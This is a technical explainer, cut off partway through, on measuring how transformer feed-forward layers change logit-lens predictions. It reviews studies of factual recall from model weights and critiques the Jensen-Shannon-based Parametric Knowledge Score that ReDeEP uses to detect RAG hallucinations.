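# Measuring how feed-forward layers change a language model's predictions, and what this shows about recall from its weights

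## How a layer's effect on the next-word prediction is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Almost all such models today are transformers, which compute these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. If a model's weights are public, anyone can also inspect the numbers passed between the layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from these numbers how a model arrives at its output. One of its simplest methods is to convert the model's internal state into a provisional prediction just before a layer and again just after it, and take the distance between the two predictions as the size of the layer's contribution.

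Much of the interest in this measurement comes from a problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which developers place retrieved documents in the prompt and expect the model to answer from them. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting failures in RAG systems, reports that models sometimes contradict the document or add claims it does not support, even when the document is accurate and relevant. One explanation is that the model used a fact stored in its weights instead. If stored facts enter the computation at one particular kind of layer, measuring how much those layers change the prediction might reveal when this happens, depending on exactly what the measure responds to.

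### The residual stream and the two steps of a block

For every token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same from the first layer to the last. The vector has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and can have tens of thousands in large models, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It begins as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token at that position. Each layer computes a new vector from it and adds the result. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, a running total that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Layers can only add to this total, so a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative.

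A transformer block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the current position. Heads therefore move information between positions, and because their outputs are added together, a researcher can treat each head separately.

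The feed-forward layer (also called the FFN or MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times as many entries, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original number of entries. Newer models often use a gated variant, but they still add the layer's output to the residual stream.

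Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the whole block as an update in two steps. For one position, and leaving out the normalisation that precedes each layer:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{prev}} + \text{attention output}$$

$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FF}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Subtracting $x_{\text{mid}}$, the snapshot before the feed-forward layer, from $x_{\text{post}}$, the snapshot after it, gives exactly what the layer added. This output still depends on the prompt, because the layer's input, $x_{\text{mid}}$, already holds whatever the attention heads have copied from earlier positions, including those of a document.

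After the last block the model normalises the vector, that is, rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token (GPT-2 has 50,257 of them). The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

### Reading an intermediate state as a prediction

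The model applies the unembedding matrix only once, at the end, but researchers can also apply it earlier. In the logit lens, they take the residual stream $x$ at any depth, apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and read the result as a distribution over next tokens. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 in a study of GPT-2.

$$q(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(x)\big)$$

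It is not obvious that this should give anything sensible. The multiplication is at least possible, because the vector has the same length at every depth. The better reason lies in the additive structure. Unrolled over all the blocks, the two-step update gives

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_k \big(\text{attention output}_k + \text{FF output}_k\big)$$

so an intermediate state is a partial sum of the very vector that the unembedding matrix normally receives. Applying the matrix to the partial sum amounts to asking what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added zero.

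The lens can still fail. One could build a network that computes the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors into a new coordinate system at every layer and undoes the rotations at the end. Its final predictions would be identical, but its intermediate readouts would be gibberish. Ordinary training probably discourages this, because a layer can leave the vector unchanged by outputting zero, whereas a rotation has to be learned. Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights, also favours many small changes over one big one. So the coordinates tend to stay roughly the same from layer to layer, and the prediction tends to form gradually. These are only tendencies, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

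Where the lens works, early layers mostly give predictions spread over many words and later layers narrow them, though Barez and colleagues note exceptions. The lens's output also does not always predict the next word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for trying out the lens, gives an example using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the lens ranks *France* first and *Paris* third for the state at the word "Tower", though neither is likely to come right after it. The state contains information about the tower's location, apparently ready for later use, and the lens translates it into the nearest vocabulary tokens.

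To measure a feed-forward layer's effect, a researcher applies the lens to $x_{\text{mid}}$ and $x_{\text{post}}$ and compares the two predictions. This comparison reflects the layer's raw output only indirectly, because the normalisation rescales each vector by its own size. If the layer adds a long vector, everything already in the stream shrinks relative to it. If the added vector points the same way as $x_{\text{mid}}$, the normalised state does not change, so the two predictions are the same however long the added vector is.

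### The distance between two predictions

The standard way to compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$ is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. One can think of it as the average extra surprise of an observer who expects $Q$ when the tokens come from $P$. $D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$ and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel P)$ generally differ. For example, with $P = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$ and $Q = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03)$, the first is 0.769 and the second is 0.554.

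An asymmetric measure is useful when there is a natural reference distribution, such as the model's final output when researchers judge an intermediate readout against it. The states before and after a layer are both provisional, so neither is a natural reference. The score then depends on an arbitrary choice of which one goes first in the formula.

KL divergence also has no upper limit. If $P = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $Q = (b, 1-b)$, then $D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$ is about 6.2 when $b$ is one in a million and about 13.1 when $b$ is one in a trillion. For practical purposes, both versions of $Q$ make the same prediction, that the first token will not occur. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many have probabilities this small, and a KL score can depend heavily on exactly how small they are.

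The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) deals with both problems. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a documentation page for a statistics library, gives the formula:

$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The JSD is always finite, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change it. Since $M_i$ is at least half of $P_i$, the ratio $P_i / M_i$ is at most 2, so no logarithm in the sum exceeds $\ln 2$, and the same holds for $Q$. The JSD therefore lies between 0, for identical distributions, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, for distributions that have no token in common. (With base-2 logarithms, the upper limit is 1.) In the example with the vanishing token, the JSD is about 0.216 whether $b$ is a millionth or a trillionth. *Inequalities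 between the Jenson Shannon and Jeffreys divergences* makes the same comparison in general form. As $b$ goes to zero, the JSD approaches a fixed value, while the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric but unbounded version of KL, grows to infinity.

Sun and colleagues compute the JSD between the readouts just before and just after a feed-forward layer and call it the Parametric Knowledge Score. The name implies that the layer adds knowledge from the weights, but the formula measures only how much the readout changes.

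### Answers from the weights and answers from the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains a short document stating that the Colosseum is in Madrid, and then asks which city the Colosseum is in. A model that answers "Madrid" has used the prompt, while one that answers "Rome" has produced information stored in its weights, which researchers call parametric recall. Lincroft and colleagues write that each run of a model can draw only on its pre-trained weights and the text in the prompt. If the text never mentions Rome, the link between the Colosseum and Rome must come from the weights.

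This test depends on the document contradicting what the model learned in training. If the document had placed the Colosseum in Rome, the answer "Rome" could have come from either the document or the model's weights, and the test couldn't show which.

The distinction concerns where the content of the answer comes from. Answering "Madrid" also requires trained weights, because the heads that find the word in the document and copy it forward learned to do so in training, but the document supplies the pairing of the building with the city. The distinction is also separate from truth. "Rome" is correct about the world, but if the user asked for the answer given in the document, it is a faithfulness hallucination, an output that contradicts the supplied text or lacks support in it. In practical RAG systems, however, the document is usually up to date and the stored fact is stale or wrong.

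All this concerns whole answers. The layer measurement is meant to go further and find the place inside the model where "Rome" overtakes "Madrid".

### A worked example with three tokens

In this simplified example, the vocabulary has three entries: Madrid (the answer in the document), Rome (the stored answer) and everything else. The table shows four things a feed-forward layer might do to the prediction at the position where the answer should appear, with probabilities listed in the order Madrid, Rome, everything else.

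| What the layer does | Before | After | JSD | Change in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the document with the stored answer | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.147 | +0.50 |
| Replaces the stored answer with the document's | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.147 | −0.50 |
| Sharpens the prediction without changing the ranking | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.150 | −0.28 |
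| Adds to a stored answer that already leads | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | 0.007 | +0.06 |

The override is the event that researchers hope to catch. The average of the two distributions is $M = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10)$, and the first half of the JSD comes from

$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.45} + 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.45} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.309 - 0.162 + 0 = 0.147$$

The two distributions mirror each other, so the other half has the same value and the JSD is also 0.147. This is only about a fifth of the maximum, even though the two leading answers have completely switched places.

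Because the JSD is symmetric, a layer that moves the prediction from Rome back to Madrid gets the same score as one that moves it from Madrid to Rome. KL divergence doesn't distinguish these two changes either, since it is 0.626 in both directions for this pair of distributions. Adding up the scores of several layers doesn't show the direction of change either. If one layer overrides the document and the next one restores its answer, the two scores sum to 0.294 even though the prediction is back where it started.

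The sharpening layer scores 0.150, slightly higher than the override. Madrid is the most likely next word both before and after this layer, but its lead is much larger afterwards, and the stored answer has lost most of its probability. The layer has moved the prediction firmly towards the document, so treating a high score as a sign of drift away from the document would wrongly rank this layer as the worst of the four.

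The opposite error is also possible, because a layer can add plenty of stored content and still score low. Suppose the stored answer, Rome, is already at 0.90 and the layer raises it to 0.96. The model is about to contradict the document and the layer makes that more likely, yet the score is about a twentieth of the override's. Under the softmax, a given change in logits moves the probabilities less when one entry is already near 1. Here the layer has raised Rome's logit by about 0.98 relative to the other two entries. The same increase applied to a prediction of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) would give roughly (0.26, 0.69, 0.06) and a JSD of 0.029, four times as much. The score therefore depends on what earlier layers have already done, and it can be low because they left the prediction little room to move.

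The problem is somewhat worse with a real vocabulary, where "everything else" is tens of thousands of separate tokens. If Madrid stays at 0.70 and Rome at 0.20 while the layer moves the remaining 0.10 from one irrelevant token to another, perhaps from "the" to "a", the three probabilities in the example don't change. But the JSD over the full vocabulary is $0.10 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.069$, nearly ten times the score of the layer that reinforced Rome.

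The divergence measures the size of a change, not which token gained. The last column of the table shows the gain for one token, which has to be chosen in advance. Neither column shows where the information came from. If the document reads "The Colosseum is in Madrid, not in Rome as many believe", an attention head could copy "Rome" from that sentence in a form that the unembedding matrix does not yet convert into a high score for Rome. The feed-forward layer could then convert it into a form that produces a high score. The two readouts might be (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), with the same JSD and the same gain for Rome as if the layer had overridden the document from memory. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to change something and run the model again, for example by deleting the mention of Rome from the document.

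## Recall from the weights when no document is supplied

When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" and has no document in its prompt, it must have recalled the pairing from its weights. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups used prompts like this, along with ordinary text, to study what feed-forward layers add to a prediction. They studied GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama-2 and other models that are now several generations old, but their results are a large part of why later researchers treat feed-forward layers as the place where recall happens.

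### Keys and values

In a standard transformer block, the feed-forward layer has about twice as many weights as the attention layer ($8d^2$ against $4d^2$, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream vector). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that all this capacity works as a memory. Their formula is only a regrouping of the ordinary computation. Let $K$ be the layer's first matrix, $V$ its second, and $f$ the nonlinear function between them. Without bias terms,

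$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of $K$ is a key and each row $v_i$ of $V$ is a value. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key, and $f$ turns the match into a coefficient. The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors weighted by their coefficients. This resembles a table lookup, except that many entries contribute at once and their coefficients don't have to sum to one. The gated layers in newer models compute each coefficient from two dot products instead of one, but their output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

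The word "memory" fits only if the keys respond to something recognisable and the values contain something related to it. To check the keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial (one key responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes"), while keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

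The evidence for the values was weaker. The researchers multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top-scoring token was the word that followed in the passage that most strongly activated the matching key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, possibly because the value vectors in those layers use a different coordinate system from the unembedding matrix. From layer 11 the share of matches rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

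A layer's output also usually depends on more than one pair. On 4,000 passages not seen in training, 10% to 50% of a layer's pairs were active at once. In at least 68% of the passages, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from that of every one of its value vectors.

The same paper contains an early version of the before-and-after comparison. The researchers compared the top token in the residual stream just before each feed-forward layer with the model's final output. The two already matched for roughly a third of the passages in the bottom few layers, and the share grew rapidly from layer 10 onwards. In the great majority of cases, the feed-forward layer did not change the top token, even though the layer's own output, read separately, usually had a different top token.

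When the top token did change, it rarely changed to the feed-forward layer's own favourite. Usually the new top token was one that neither the residual stream nor the layer's output had ranked first, which Geva and colleagues call a "compromise". An example with invented logits shows how this can happen:

| | people | same | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
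| Output of the feed-forward layer | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual stream after the layer | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

"People" scores highest in the residual stream and "other" scores highest in the layer, but the model predicts "same" because it scores fairly high in both. The researchers suggested that feed-forward layers might often work by "vetoing" the leading token, so that a runner-up replaces it. They also read 100 cases in which the final feed-forward layer changed the top token. In 66 the new word was unrelated in meaning ("people" became "same"), and in 34 it was related ("later" became "earlier").

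The experiments use ordinary Wikipedia passages rather than tests of factual recall, and the next word is often something like "of" or "the". The results support the view that feed-forward layers detect patterns in the input and adjust the next-word prediction accordingly. Such a pattern could be a stored fact, a common phrase or a rule of grammar, and a large change in the prediction across a layer doesn't show which. The "compromise" cases are harder still to interpret, because the word ranked first after the layer may not be the one the layer itself scored highest.

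### How a value vector raises and lowers tokens

A follow-up study, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at what each value vector does to the prediction. Write $m_i$ for the coefficient of value vector $v_i$ and $e_w$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $w$. If the layer added only this one weighted vector, and leaving out the final normalisation, the probability of $w$ would become

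$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\, \exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The first factor is the weight the token already has from the residual stream. The second is a multiplier from the value vector. Suppose $m_i = 2$ and the dot product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 0.35 for "coffee" and −0.10 for "Paris". The vector then multiplies the weight of "coffee" by $e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$ and that of "Paris" by $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.8$, before the softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. The dot products don't change after training, so each value vector ranks the whole vocabulary the same way for every prompt. The prompt affects only the coefficient $m_i$, which sets how strongly the layer applies that ranking.

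To see what these rankings contain, the researchers sampled 120 value vectors from a 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from the Wikipedia model, and annotators looked for a common theme among the 30 highest-ranked tokens of each. One GPT-2 vector ranked "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another ranked "which", "whose" and "whom" there. The annotators could assign 37% of the top tokens to a theme in GPT-2 and 55.1% in the Wikipedia model. Unlike the earlier analysis of keys, this study included a control. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figures were 16% and 22.7%, so people find some themes in noise, but considerably fewer.

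The themes are categories, like drinks or relative pronouns. A vector that promotes words for drinks does not record a specific fact, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome. If a layer adds such a fact, it presumably does so by combining many vectors, and the annotators found the combination harder to interpret than the individual vectors. When they looked at the output of a whole feed-forward layer and left out themes made up only of function words and punctuation, they could explain just 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 19.7% in the Wikipedia model. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same decomposition and rates the individual vectors almost as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into interpretable parts.

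The 2022 study also revisited the idea of a veto by measuring how much the ten largest weighted value vectors in a layer contributed to a chosen token's score. When a feed-forward layer in a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the eventual answer into first place permanently, the largest contribution averaged 8.5, the smallest −4.9 and the mean 1.3. When a layer pushed the leading token out of first place, that token's contributions ranged from −3.6 to 4.0 and averaged 0.1. The displaced token seems to lose its place mainly because other tokens' scores rise, so Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work by promoting tokens.

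This conclusion is somewhat less firm than it looks, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A vector can make a positive contribution to a token's logit and still lower its probability, for example by adding 1 to that logit and 2 to every other. Whether a vector promotes a token therefore depends on what it adds to the other tokens' logits as well. The pattern also broke down in the last few layers, where some vectors strongly demoted the leading token.

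About 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors produced many of the most extreme contributions, which had little to do with knowledge. These vectors promoted either very common tokens or, in the upper layers, very rare ones. They were mostly active when the input was three tokens or shorter, or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. A method that treats large updates as signs of recall would have to exclude cases like these.

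There is also some causal evidence that turning up a value vector moves the output in the direction its top-ranked tokens suggest, at least for a broad quality like politeness. The researchers picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at a high value. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though general prediction became slightly worse.

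### From Poland to Warsaw

The clearest demonstration of a feed-forward layer supplying a fact comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. Their main model was GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. The prompt gives one solved example, the capital of Somalia, and then asks for the capital of Poland. The researchers applied the logit lens after every block at the position where the answer should appear. They then repeated the test with two extra sentences at the start of the prompt, stating the capitals of Somalia and Poland. The top tokens were as follows:

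| Layer | Answer not in the prompt | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16–18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19–23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

Without the extra sentences, the prediction goes through three stages. The model first ranks the country, "Poland", highest, although that would be a wrong answer. At layer 19, it switches abruptly to the capital, which then stays the top token to the end. Merullo and colleagues found the same switch from the word in the question to the answer across several models and tasks, at similar relative depths, and it looked sharper in larger models.

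They traced the switch to the feed-forward layer. In layer 19, after the attention layer has added its output, the lens still shows "Poland". The feed-forward layer then adds a vector $o$, and the lens shows "Warsaw".

The vector $o$ could contain the word "Warsaw" or something like the instruction "replace the country with its capital". To find out which, the researchers saved $o$ and used it in a prompt that had nothing to do with capitals, a repeating string of the words "table mug free China". The model would normally continue the pattern with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward layers from about layer 18 to the end with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

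The same vector therefore leads to Warsaw from one starting point and to Beijing from another. This resembles word2vec, a 2013 method that gave each word a fixed vector, in which the step from "man" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". The result also complicates the idea that the feed-forward layer stores the fact. A vector taken from a prompt about Poland does not contain the pairing of China with Beijing. That pairing must come from elsewhere in the weights, perhaps from how the model arranges its vectors for countries and cities, or from the attention layers, which still ran during the test.

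The vector worked well on average but not reliably. Across the dataset of 248 countries and territories, it raised the correct capital from about 10th to about 3rd place, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to weak associations for countries that seldom appear in the training data. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, a larger model, the same procedure worked strongly for capitalising lowercase words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming past tenses.

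It also seems to apply only to one-to-one relations. The researchers found no sign of the intermediate "Poland" stage when they asked for a person's nationality, a country's official language or what kind of animal an anaconda is. Many questions people ask a RAG system also involve relations that aren't one-to-one. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that such arithmetic works only within a part of the model's activations that carries meaning, because much of the rest encodes things like spelling.

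When the prompt contains the answer, the model skips the country stage, and "Warsaw" appears three layers earlier. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the feed-forward layers were still necessary by removing them in groups, starting from the top of the model. In all six models, accuracy fell much sooner when the model had to recall the capital than when it could copy it. So the feed-forward update that turns Poland into Warsaw is largely unnecessary when "Warsaw" is already in the text.

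The results that the paper highlights for this test come from a different task, in which BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, had to name the colour of an object in a list. In one version it could copy the colour as written ("brown"), and in the other it had to capitalise it ("Brown"). After the researchers removed 24 feed-forward layers, accuracy fell by 17% in the copying version and by 73% in the other, down to 1%. This comparison does not depend on the logit lens, which matters because the lens reportedly fails on BLOOM. But capitalising a word is hardly recalling a fact. The result shows that the upper feed-forward layers are needed to produce a token that is not in the prompt, which is a broader function than recall.

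Removing a layer tests whether the model can do without it, and a model can often do without a layer that changes the prediction a good deal, for instance one that makes an already leading answer more certain. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that feed-forward layers make larger updates when a model recalls than when it copies. The prompt also stated the true capital, so the document and the weights agreed. The experiment didn't test what the layers do when the two conflict, as when a document places the Colosseum in Madrid.

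### What later studies found in newer models

Merullo and colleagues looked at the position of the answer, fairly late in the network. Other researchers had used causal tracing and located recall in early feed-forward layers at the question's subject, such as at the last token of "Colosseum". Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested this causal tracing finding on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model could recall.

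The claim held for GPT models and most Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention layers seemed to matter at least as much as feed-forward layers. Setting the outputs of five consecutive early attention layers to zero at the subject's last token sharply reduced the number of relevant words that most Qwen models could produce. DeepSeek models built on Qwen partly shared this pattern, and so did the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, so the divide doesn't follow model families exactly.

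Another test by Choe and colleagues gave a different result. They corrupted the subject, restored the internal state at one point, and then prevented selected layers from responding to the restoration. In the layers where the restoration's effect was most concentrated, doing this to feed-forward layers removed 83.6% of the effect in a small Qwen model, while doing it to attention layers removed only 8.3%. By this measure, Qwen depends on feed-forward layers as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can reach the same place through other attention layers. They may well be right, but they proposed this explanation after the tests had disagreed.

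Other recent work mostly supports a role for feed-forward layers, but not as the only site of recall. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that early feed-forward and attention layers mattered at the named entity's tokens in every language model it tested, as did middle-to-late layers at the last position. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) disabled groups of layers and found that factual answers were more strongly linked to feed-forward layers than to attention. *ACE* (2025) found that the relevant activity for a question about which sport Tim Duncan plays was in deeper layers in Qwen3-8B than in GPT-J. This is only one question, but it fits the impression that the layers involved in recall vary between models. A score that adds up changes over a fixed set of feed-forward layers could therefore work on one model and miss much of the recall in another.

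A feed-forward layer that clearly promotes the right answer may not be the layer that recalled it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several correct answers, points out that a layer may retrieve a fact from its own weights or amplify one that an earlier layer put into the residual stream. The two can look the same from outside, and a model may well store the same fact in several places, so that recall and amplification alternate from layer to layer. The study leaves separating them to future work.

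### Errors from too little recall

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied what goes wrong inside a model when it answers a factual question incorrectly with no document to rely on. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions to three models. Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) answered 49.7% correctly, Pythia (6.9 billion) 24.8%, and GPT-J (6 billion) 26.6%.

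In one account, recall has two steps. Feed-forward layers first add information about the subject at the subject's own position, and attention layers then select the part needed to answer the question at the end of the prompt. An error could come from either step. Suppose the question is where the Colosseum is. If the feed-forward layers add no information about Rome at "Colosseum", the attention layers have nothing useful to select. Even if that information is there, the model might still select something else.

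To distinguish these cases, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward layer alone, at the subject's last token. Unlike a comparison of the residual stream before and after the layer, this reading contains nothing that earlier layers added. They ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by this reading and recorded the true answer's best rank across all layers. They counted the fact as retrieved if that rank was within the top 1% of the vocabulary, which means 320 or better for Llama-2, with its vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and 502 or better for Pythia and GPT-J.

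For the vast majority of questions that a model answered correctly, the true answer passed this threshold. The wrong answers split into two groups:

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer never in the top 1% (failure to retrieve) | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| True answer in the top 1% in some layer (failure to select) | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The threshold is easy to pass, because an answer needs to pass it in only one layer. If the true answer's rank were random and independent in every layer, it would still land in the top 1% at least once in about 28% of cases for a model with 32 layers, and in about 25% for GPT-J, which has 28. These are only rough guides, because real layers aren't independent. The figures for Llama-2 and Pythia are far above this level, but GPT-J's 32.7% is not far above it. Some of GPT-J's "failures to select" could easily be cases where the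 model failed to retrieve the answer, but the answer passed the threshold by chance.

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than more recent models. However, Pythia was slightly less accurate than GPT-J on these questions, even though its retrieval failures were less than half as common. This contrast may partly reflect how well the logit lens works on each model. Yu and colleagues warn that the lens is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

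Two further tests support the split. In the first, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the true answer, and exchanged individual internal outputs between the runs with and without noise. The outputs that mattered most came from lower feed-forward layers at the subject for failures to retrieve, and from upper attention layers at the end of the prompt for failures to select. In the second test, noise failed to correct the error 86% of the time for failures to retrieve but only 45% of the time for failures to select, as one would expect if the model were already close to giving the right answer in the second group. The paper also states that models are less certain when they fail to retrieve, but its averages show slightly lower entropy there (4.54 against 4.76), which would mean more certainty.

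They then tried to repair both steps by fine-tuning with an extra objective that made the true answer more prominent in feed-forward outputs and favoured it over the wrong answer in attention outputs. On reworded versions of questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains for Pythia and GPT-J were about nine percentage points. Since the objective changed both kinds of layer at once, these results don't show how much of the gain came from stronger recall.

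*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) is the closest follow-up on newer models. It reads the residual stream at the end of the prompt instead of feed-forward outputs at the subject, so it isn't a direct replication. Its test is also harder, because the first token of the correct answer must outscore up to eight decoys (answers to other questions of the same kind) somewhere in the middle layers. In eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, 23% to 42% of failures passed this test with the logit lens, and 27% to 31% passed with a probe trained for the purpose. With a control probe trained on shuffled labels, 10% to 15% passed, about what one would expect from picking one of nine candidates at random.

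So there are still errors in which the correct answer is detectable inside the model but the model gives a different one. They look like a minority here, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 70% or more for Llama-2 and Pythia. The methods differ too much to say whether the models have changed. The three readers that Ruscio and Thompson tried also disagreed about many individual questions, and only 10% to 16% of failures passed with all three.

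Their most relevant experiment used pairs of prompts that ask the same question in different formats, where the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. They took the outputs of the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network from the successful run and inserted them into the failing run. This corrected the first token of the answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, while outputs from a different question did so in fewer than 10%. Attention outputs from the same layers also helped, but they clearly outperformed the different-question control in only two of the eight models. There were only 18 to 45 pairs per model, and the inserted outputs may pass on information from earlier layers. Still, the model plainly has the fact in these cases, and late feed-forward layers help produce the answer in the successful run in a way they don't in the failing one.

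Here, late feed-forward layers also help determine which answer the model gives, so the roles are less separate than in the earlier study, where feed-forward layers retrieve and attention layers select. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own rare correct answers can make a fact reliably available without teaching the model anything new. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model recalled the fact too weakly, even though its weights contain it.

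When no document is available, a model might answer "Athens" to the question about the Colosseum because its feed-forward layers added too little of "Rome". In that case, a larger contribution from the weights would have prevented the error. *ReDeEP* attributes errors to too much recall, but in a setting where the document already supplies the answer. A large change to the prediction from feed-forward layers therefore can't be a sign of hallucination in general. A detector tuned on questions with documents might well flag correct answers and miss wrong ones on questions without documents.

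## ReDeEP and the Parametric Knowledge Score

When the prompt contains a document with the correct answer, a model doesn't need to recall that answer, so a large contribution from its weights looks more suspicious than it would without the document. Sun and colleagues developed this idea in a paper published at ICLR in 2025. They argue that models depart from correct documents because late feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge to the residual stream, while the content that attention heads copy from the document is lost before it reaches the answer.

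A disagreement between the document and the weights doesn't always lead to an error. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a document reports that China's Chang'e-6 mission brought back 1,935.3 grams of lunar samples. Llama-2-70B has a different figure stored, 1,731 grams, but answers with the document's figure. In another example, the document states that 3D ultrasound pictures are good between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and best between weeks 24 and 30, but the model incorrectly recommends weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures.

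The ultrasound error is not a clear case of recall, however. Sun and colleagues list the model's stored answer as weeks 24 to 32, but the range the model gave appears in the document, as the time for good pictures rather than the best ones. A model can evidently depart from a document without reproducing a stored fact, and a score meant to measure recall would have to distinguish such errors from recall.

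### How the two scores work

With $q$ again standing for the logit-lens prediction, Sun and colleagues compute the Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) for layer $l$, token $t$ and an answer $r$ with $|r|$ tokens as

$$P_l(t) = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_{\text{mid}}^{\,l}) \parallel q(x_{\text{post}}^{\,l})\big), \qquad P_l(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r} P_l(t)$$

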